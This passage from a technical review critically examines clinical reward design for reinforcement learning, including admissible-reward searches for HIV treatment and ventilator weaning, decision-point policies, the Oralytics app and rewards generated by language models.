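where $V$ is the amount of virus, $E$ is the number of white blood cells that target it, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are 1 when the patient receives the drug in question and 0 otherwise. A step on the first drug costs 9,800 and a step on the second only 180. Prasad and colleagues rewrite the reward with three features, for virus, white blood cells and treatment, and give the true weights as (−0.1, 0.5, 0.4). The records came from an imperfect expert trained on this true reward.

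A designer who knows that virus and side effects are bad and white blood cells are good, but not how much each matters, might propose the reward (−1/3, 1/3, −1/3). After 20 rounds with $\Delta_c=2$ and $\Delta_e=0.8$, the search for the nearest admissible reward returned (−0.11, 0.57, −0.32). A designer who thought only of white blood cells would propose (0, 1, 0), and from there the search returned (−0.14, 0.83, −0.04).

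Both proposals are misspecified. The first gives its weights sensible signs, but its weight on the virus is more than three times too large. The search corrected that weight almost exactly. The second proposal leaves out the virus and the side effects. The search added both missing penalties, although the one on treatment is a tenth of the true weight.

This reading assumes that the true treatment weight is −0.4, not the printed 0.4. A positive weight can reproduce the true reward only if the treatment feature is negative, and then a negative weight would reward giving drugs. Yet Prasad and colleagues describe the final −0.04 as a penalty on drugs, and they recommend negative treatment weights to a designer who wants fewer side effects. If −0.4 is right, the first search reduced the distance to the true weights from 0.29 to 0.11. If 0.4 is right, the distance fell only from 0.79 to 0.72,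 and the final reward encourages drug use that the true reward penalises. The sign cannot be determined from the tests, since the three HIV rewards that passed the strictest thresholds had treatment weights of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4.

The repair worked because the records came from an imperfect expert who did almost as well under the true reward as the best policy and made similar choices. The true reward should therefore pass both tests easily, so moving a faulty reward towards the admissible ones tends to move it towards the true one. If the expert had learned from a reward that ignored side effects, the same search would have moved the designer's weights towards that reward instead. Nobody can assume that the clinicians' decisions in hospital records reflect the right goal.

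Some of the movement may also be noise. In the 2019 preprint, (0, 1, 0) is one of the three HIV rewards admitted at the thresholds given for the search, so a search for the nearest admissible reward should have returned it unchanged, but it returned (−0.14, 0.83, −0.04). The random noise in each round and the averaging at the end could explain the shift. The 2020 paper reports the same final weights to two decimals, despite a looser evaluability threshold (0.8 instead of 0.6). Neither version reports how simulated patients fared under the repaired rewards, although the simulator could have measured this directly.

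### A reward for weaning patients from ventilators

A mechanical ventilator supports patients who cannot breathe well enough alone, and weaning is the process of taking them off it. Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, describe why weaning is hard to time. Long ventilation is associated with pneumonia, delirium and higher mortality. If clinicians remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back within two or three days, which causes severe discomfort and can prolong the patient's stay. Physicians often err on the side of waiting, and the clinical literature doesn't agree on the best protocol.

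The 2017 reward had seven terms, including ones for stable vital signs, successful removal of the tube and time on the ventilator. A constant set the importance of each term, but the paper does not give the values. Prasad and colleagues reported "considerable sensitivity" to these constants and called for a more principled way to design the reward. When Yu and colleagues used the same seven terms, the policy from equal weights matched nearly all of the clinicians' ventilator decisions, but the policies from three random sets of weights matched only 35% to 46%.

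For the admissibility study, Prasad and colleagues reduced the reward to three penalties:

- for each hour on the ventilator beyond the first 48;
- for each hour off the ventilator if the patient later needs the tube again (reintubation);
- for abnormal vital signs and other measurements while the patient is off the ventilator.

The ventilator experiment used 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, with 3,000 for training policies and 3,883 for testing them. Every hour, the policy chooses whether the patient should be on or off the ventilator, based on 32 numbers that include age, ventilator settings and vital signs. The discount factor is 0.9, so a penalty 48 hours away counts for about 0.6% of an immediate one. The penalty for long ventilation therefore has almost no effect on the policy's choices early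 in a stay.

The data include only patients who were successfully discharged. The 2017 study also excluded all other patients, on the grounds that better weaning was unlikely to have changed their outcomes. But if some patients died after clinicians removed the tube too soon, leaving them out makes early weaning look safer than it was.

With $\Delta_c=1.8$ and $\Delta_e=0.4$, the admissible rewards clustered at large negative weights on the duration penalty, which turn it into a reward for keeping patients on the ventilator. Prasad and colleagues then started the search from (1, 0, 0), which penalises only long ventilation, and it returned (0.72, 0.14, 0.14). They argue that the added penalties discourage premature weaning without simply rewarding long ventilation. But the new reward is far from the admissible cluster, and they do not report applying the two tests to the final averaged weights.

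Three penalties give negative values, so Prasad and colleagues must have added a constant before applying the consistency test. Neither version gives that constant for the ventilator data, so other researchers could not reproduce the admissible set from the papers alone.

### Errors in the printed formulas

Both versions print the duration feature, for a patient who has been on the ventilator for $D$ hours, as

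$$\phi_1=-\min\big(0,\tanh 0.1(D-48)\big).$$

This equals 0.98 at 24 hours and 0 from 48 hours on, so a positive weight would reward ventilation during the first two days and have no effect after that. Matching the description requires "max" instead of "min", which gives 0 until 48 hours and −0.98 at 72 hours.

The difference reverses the meaning of the weights. With "max", the starting reward (1, 0, 0) discourages long ventilation, and the cluster of negative weights favours keeping patients on the ventilator. With "min", (1, 0, 0) encourages ventilation for the first two days, and the cluster favours early weaning. Prasad and colleagues interpret the cluster as favouring caution about weaning, which fits "max", so the mistake is probably in the printed formula rather than the experiment, though only the code could confirm this.

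The definition of the feature for abnormal measurements also has an error. It counts a value as abnormal if it is below the lower limit or below the upper limit, but the second condition should be "above the upper limit". As written, the definition would count every normal value as abnormal and every excessively high value as normal.

The 2017 reward may have a similar problem. The paper's text describes a cost for each additional hour on the ventilator, but the formula adds that term's constant instead of subtracting it. Yu and colleagues copied the formula and restricted the constants to values between 0 and 1. Their method gave this term the largest weight, 0.28, and they concluded that doctors care about the cost of extra hours. If their program used the formula as printed, the result means that doctors' decisions looked as if extra hours were rewarded.

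### How much evidence supports the new policies

Prasad and colleagues compared effective sample sizes on the test admissions before and after the search to check whether it made policies easier to evaluate. The weights below are for long ventilation, reintubation and abnormal measurements, in that order.

| Starting weights | Final weights, 2020 | Effective sample size, 2020 | Effective sample size, 2019 preprint |
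|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | 8 → 14 | 2.0 → 13.3 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (−0.07, 0.77, 0.16) | 304 → 352 | 24.6 → 32.7 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.15, −0.21, 0.66) | 32 → 37 | 113.1 → 119.1 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.24, 0.51, 0.25) | 16 → 33 | 79.9 → 95.6 |

The effective sample size rose in every case, but the two versions differ on which reward the records support best. The reward based on reintubation ranked first by a wide margin in the 2020 version but third in the preprint, where the reward based on abnormal measurements ranked first. Both versions use the same number of admissions and the same split between training and testing. The changed thresholds cannot explain why the figure for (0, 1, 0) went from 24.6 to 304, because that figure describes the policy before any search. Neither version explains the difference. The final weights also changed, and in the preprint the search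 from (1, 0, 0) ended at (0.82, 0.13, 0.05).

An effective sample size of 14 is very little evidence from a test set of 3,883 admissions. If none of 14 patients needed reintubation, the true rate could still be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. With 8 patients the limit would be 31%, so the search helped, but not enough to show that a policy is safe. The effective sample sizes would probably be smaller for whole stays, because Prasad and colleagues calculated them on shortened sequences of about 20 steps, and importance weights usually become more unequal as the number of decisions grows.

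A larger effective sample size also doesn't mean that the reward is better. A policy that copied the clinicians exactly would have the largest possible effective sample size, because every admission would be weighted equally, but it would not improve on their decisions. The search that started from abnormal measurements ended with a weight of −0.21 on the reintubation penalty, so it rewards the policy for taking patients off the ventilator who later need the tube again, which no clinician would want. A designer could constrain the signs of the weights during the search, but neither version describes doing so.

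### Clinicians' reluctance to wean

Prasad and colleagues expected the records to reflect clinicians' caution, and they say the admissible rewards cluster in the direction of that known bias. The main objection to the method is that its tests, which are supposed to catch a designer's omissions, can also reject a reward justifiably designed to shorten ventilation, because clinicians seldom did what it recommends.

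Riachi and colleagues raise a similar objection to inverse reinforcement learning but also partly defend it. They argue that a new policy must not stray too far from clinicians' practice, so the reward that leads to an improvement is probably close to one that explains current practice. The inferred reward may therefore be a useful starting point. Prasad and colleagues have a stronger defence because their consistency test leaves room to improve on the clinicians.

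They suggest a larger $\Delta_c$ when the experts seem severely biased, but raising the threshold can admit rewards for weaning too late as well as rewards for weaning earlier, because it does not specify a direction. Raising it also leaves the evaluability test unchanged, and that test favours whatever clinicians did often, as it favoured mistaken moves to the left on the map.

Prasad and colleagues also present the method as a way to improve practice gradually. Clinicians would adopt a policy slightly different from their own, and the new records would support a further change. The preprint describes this as repeated deployment and evaluation, but neither study used its policies to treat patients. Neither version reports whether the final policies would wean patients earlier or later than the clinicians did, so it is unclear whether the first step would reduce the bias.

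Their remaining suggestion is to give more weight to the better clinicians, so that the policy resembles the best of them instead of the average. But ranking clinicians requires a measure of good weaning, which the reward was meant to supply. Reintubation rates alone would not be enough, because a clinician who always waits too long may have a very low rate. And if nearly everyone waits too long, even the best clinicians in the records may wait too long.

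## Limiting treatment changes and redesigning rewards after 2020

Two studies co-written by Doshi-Velez seem to conflict on how much changing the reward affects the learned policy. If the effect were small, there would be little need to test rewards against the records.

### How much the choice of reward matters

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, varied the design choices behind a standard deep-learning method for sepsis. They used records of 7,956 patients, hourly steps and 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Their short-term reward, taken from Peng and colleagues, was the fall in predicted mortality from one step to the next. Their long-term rewards combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, in varying proportions. Every long-term reward led to more frequent high doses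 of fluid, and in one setting the policy chose the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. The long-term rewards also made the chosen treatments vary more between training runs that differed only in their random starting values.

Lu and colleagues' method of selecting policies may have contributed to the high doses. They trained five policies in each setting and kept one. For the short-term reward, they kept the policy with the best off-policy evaluation. That evaluation was not feasible for the long-term rewards, so they chose using the network's own action values, which favours a network that overestimates them. But this selection method can't explain the disagreement between runs.

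When Lu and colleagues left past treatments out of the patient's state, the policy recommended vasopressors at every step. Switching from hourly to four-hour steps made vasopressor recommendations 40% more frequent. They suspect that many of the odd recommendations come from extrapolating beyond the treatments in the records.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, found much less sensitivity to the reward. They studied four options for patients with low blood pressure: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. The policy could choose a treatment only if the records held at least 20 similar cases in which clinicians had chosen it. A state with more than one such treatment is a decision point. Zhang and colleagues grouped these states into 33 clusters, left out the parts of each stay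 that contained no decision point, and computed the best policy for the clusters.

They repeated this with three rewards. The first depended on blood pressure and urine output at each step, the second on the mortality rate for each cluster and treatment, and the third was 1 for survival and 0 for death. The resulting policies differed slightly but largely resembled the clinicians' practice.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
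|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.11 | 3,884 |
| Blood pressure and urine reward | −0.93 | 1,945 |
| Mortality rate reward | −0.94 | 1,895 |
| Survival reward | −0.94 | 1,921 |

Zhang and colleagues don't state which reward these values use. It can't be the survival reward, which is never negative. The effective sample sizes are far above the 14 to 352 that Prasad and colleagues reached after their searches on a test set of almost the same size. Staying close to clinicians' practice raises the effective sample size, but Zhang and colleagues also capped the largest 5% of the importance weights. Capping makes the weights more equal, so it also raises the effective sample size if the calculation uses the capped weights. It tends to pull the estimate towards the clinicians' value as well.

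Restricting the treatments probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Where only one treatment has enough records, every reward leads to the same choice, and treatments that clinicians rarely gave are unavailable, so the three policies are similar partly because of the restriction. But the studies also differ in their patients, algorithms and number of treatments, and neither tested its method both with and without the restriction. They also used different measures. Lu and colleagues compared how often each policy chose each treatment, and they found training runs with similar estimated values but different vasopressor use. Three nearly equal values alone would therefore be weak evidence that the policies are similar, and Zhang and colleagues' direct comparison of the policies is stronger evidence.

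Results can still depend on other modelling choices when treatments are restricted. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) excluded treatments clinicians were unlikely to choose and kept the reward fixed at +100 for survival. They varied the time step from one to eight hours, and the effect on performance depended on how they modelled the clinicians during training.

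### Deferring to the clinician

Doshi-Velez and three co-authors later developed the idea into a general algorithm, Decision Points RL, which Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, describe. For a treatment $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm counts the matching records, $n(s,a)$. It also estimates the average return after that treatment, $\hat Q(s,a)$, and the average after any treatment, $\hat V(s)$. A treatment is eligible if

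$$n(s,a)\ge N\quad\text{and}\quad \hat Q(s,a)\ge\hat V(s).$$

The policy recommends an eligible treatment if there is one and otherwise defers to the clinician. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decision point, this definition requires only a single well-recorded treatment with at least average results.

Hospital patients never match exactly, so the version for hospital data counts records whose measurements lie within a set distance. Suppose it finds 100 such records (the numbers are invented):

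| Treatment | Records | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids | 60 | 10 |
| Vasopressor | 30 | 14 |
| Both | 10 | 18 |

The average over all 100 is 12. With $N=50$ the algorithm defers, because fluids did worse than average and the other options have too few records. With $N=30$ it recommends a vasopressor, and with $N=10$ it recommends both. Some treatment always does at least as well as the average, so this version never defers because the clinicians' usual treatment looks best, only because there are too few records.

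Sharma and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse than the clinicians the policy can be. For the version with a finite list of states, let $v_b$ be the value of the clinicians' policy and $v$ the value of the new one. The possible loss is then

$$v_b-v\ \le\ \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(C/\delta)}{N}},$$

except with a probability of at most $\delta$. Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and $C$ is the number of state-treatment pairs with at least $N$ records. Earlier bounds of this kind grow with the total number of states and treatments, whereas this one depends only on the well-recorded pairs.

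The bound is still very loose. With $N=50$, 100 such pairs, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, it allows a loss of 39 times $V_{\max}$, although no policy can lose more than $V_{\max}$. It becomes informative only at about 76,000 records per pair. In practice, the protection comes from the policy rarely departing from what clinicians do.

For the hospital test, Sharma and colleagues chose intensive care patients with at least seven low blood pressure readings in their first 72 hours. They used 500 stays for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The possible treatments were 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Decision Points RL, with $N=50$, was the only one of four methods whose estimated value exceeded the clinicians', and it deferred more than 95% of the time. The value estimate combines importance sampling with a learned model of returns,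 and Sharma and colleagues expect both to be inaccurate for some kinds of patients.

Decision Points RL can correct a mistake that most clinicians make, as long as enough of them do something better. In one simulation, the expert moved correctly around a grid except in a few squares, where it chose the worst move 90% of the time. Across 500 simulated datasets, the algorithm did about as well as the other methods on average and better in the worst 5% of cases. Ventilator weaning could be harder, because if very few clinicians weaned patients early, the algorithm would defer to usual practice on whether to wean early, even if that is the question the designer wants to answer.

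### A restricted policy can still have the wrong reward

Decision Points RL measures improvement by the reward. Suppose the reward is based only on blood pressure, and 60 of 150 similar patients received a high dose of a vasopressor. Those 60 records are enough for the algorithm to consider the high dose. If these patients' blood pressure rises most, the dose also has an above-average return, and the algorithm recommends it even if it causes harm later. More records would make the estimated return more precise without making the treatment safer.

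Searching for an admissible reward could at least change the weights, although the consistency test may miss the same omission. Restricting the policy limits the damage because patients can receive only treatments that clinicians often gave in similar cases. A designer could do both, but neither decision-point study by Doshi-Velez and her co-authors does so or cites the admissible-rewards paper. Sharma and colleagues don't define the reward for their hospital experiment, so readers can't tell whether the estimated improvement would matter to patients.

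A high count also can't correct for information missing from the records. If clinicians gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked stronger at the bedside, and the records didn't capture that impression, the treatment's average return would be too high.

### What clinicians can catch

Doshi-Velez and her coauthors repeatedly turn to clinicians to find such faults. Lu and colleagues give a good reason for this, reporting that slightly different design choices lead to very different policies that all appear superior to current practice. One of their variants was the policy that gave vasopressors at every step, which they call obviously harmful. They propose looking for recommendations shared by policies from many settings, then asking experts whether these are plausible.

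The decision-point studies make that kind of review practical. Intensivists could go through Zhang and colleagues' 33 clusters and discuss whether each recommendation made sense or might reflect an unrecorded difference between patients. Sharma and colleagues argue that physicians have few changes to review when a policy usually defers. But these studies don't measure how reliably experts catch mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, don't report how many recommendations the intensivists rejected.

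### Oralytics, where researchers could collect new data

Researchers can check a reward more directly if they can try the policy. In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), including Doshi-Velez, designed the reward for Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send a message. The researchers judge success by brushing quality $Q$, the seconds spent brushing minus the seconds of excessive pressure, capped at 180.

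The algorithm is a bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that considers only the immediate result of each action. It runs reliably with little data, but it ignores the risk that frequent messages will annoy people and lose their effect. Trella and colleagues therefore train it on a different reward,

$$R=Q-C,$$

where $C$ is a cost that applies only when the algorithm sends a message. There is one penalty if the person has brushed well over the past week and received messages more than about half the time, and another if anyone has received them more than about 80% of the time. The cost is a rough substitute for the future benefit that an annoying message destroys.

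The learning reward thus deliberately differs from the goal, and brushing quality remains the measure of success. Nobody in the earlier brushing studies had received messages, so Trella and colleagues had to tune the penalties in simulations that assumed how messages would affect brushing.

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 people for 70 days each, and 72 had usable data. To test whether the algorithm had learned, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with messages that had no advantage in that situation. They compared these simulations with the real trial and found good evidence that the algorithm had learned to send evening messages to people who had brushed poorly, had received few messages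 and had not opened the app the day before. In one of the morning situations, the apparent learning was no more than chance would produce.

These results concern the algorithm's predictions of the learning reward, which includes a penalty for sending messages, so a message that looks ineffective might still improve brushing a little. Trella and colleagues leave the main health outcomes to a separate analysis and don't test whether the penalty improved brushing. They planned a second, randomised phase for spring 2025.

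### Rewards from language models

Other researchers have also written about designing clinical rewards. In *Reward the Reward Designer*, a 2025 position paper, Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for applying reinforcement learning to clinical data collected over time. They draw guidelines from case studies and want the field to benchmark rewards and publish them as research contributions in their own right.

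Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, automate the design. They give a language model summary statistics from the records, and it selects important measurements and writes candidate rewards as computer code. Each candidate has the form

$$r=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)-\lambda C(a),$$

where $\Phi$ scores the patient's health and $C$ penalises high doses. The health score gives less weight to old measurements and to later hours of the stay. Survival is not part of the reward. Xu and colleagues use it to choose among the candidates, along with two other criteria: whether the reward is lower when measurements are out of date, and whether it is higher when patients improve with little treatment.

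They compared the resulting policies with policies from hand-written rewards on three tasks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Patients | Clinicians | Best hand-written reward | medR with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 7,501 | −54.5 | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) |
| Ventilation | 2,168 | −56.9 | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) |
| Dialysis | 857 | −87.6 | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

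The improvement over hand-written rewards is clear only for ventilation. All the values also depend on a reward that another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated for scoring, so policies trained on similar rewards may have an advantage.

As with Peng and colleagues' reward, the health terms nearly cancel over a stay, leaving the discounted final score minus the initial one. In Xu and colleagues' example sepsis reward, the health score also halves every 48 hours. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient's condition after 72 hours counts for only about 17% of its full value, while the penalty for each dose applies from the hour it is given. This favours less treatment, and Xu and colleagues find that their policies use lower doses than policies from hand-written rewards do.

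Their selection criteria check how the reward scores the care that clinicians gave but, unlike the admissibility tests, don't check the policy that the reward produces. A reward can rank past patients sensibly and still lead to a policy that few records resemble. The training method discourages rare treatments, but the main results don't include effective sample sizes, which would show how much evidence remains for evaluating the policy.

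Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, learn the reward from discharge summaries instead. A language model reads each summary and scores the patient's course from 1 (rapid death) to 5 (good recovery). It also rates how much the summary reveals about sepsis care. A neural network then learns a reward $r$ for each step such that patients with higher scores tend to have higher totals. If $R_i$ is the total for patient $i$, the probability that $i$ had a better course than $j$ is

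$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

Pairs with a larger difference in scores and more informative summaries count for more in training. The scores also distinguish between survivors.

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Across the 25,370 intensive care stays, the learned reward correlated at 0.48 with days free of organ support, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on survival. The survival reward was more closely related to mortality.

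The evidence for the policy is weaker. Tan and colleagues measured how far each patient's treatment was from the policy's recommendations. Patients whose treatment was closer did better, and results were similar in a Dutch database. This analysis resembles the plot of mortality against dose differences that Gottesman and colleagues had criticised. For a policy that never treats anyone, the distance is the dose a patient received. Sicker patients receive more, so even that policy would seem to be associated with good outcomes. Tan and colleagues adjust for how ill patients were at the start but not for later deterioration. They compare the policy with a random one, but comparing it with never treating would have been more revealing.

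Neither Xu and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues cite the admissible-rewards paper, but Tan and colleagues cite *Inverse Reward Design*. Tan and colleagues chose not to use off-policy evaluation because each of their policies had learned from a different reward, which makes their estimated values hard to compare. They could have scored every policy by survival and reported effective sample sizes.
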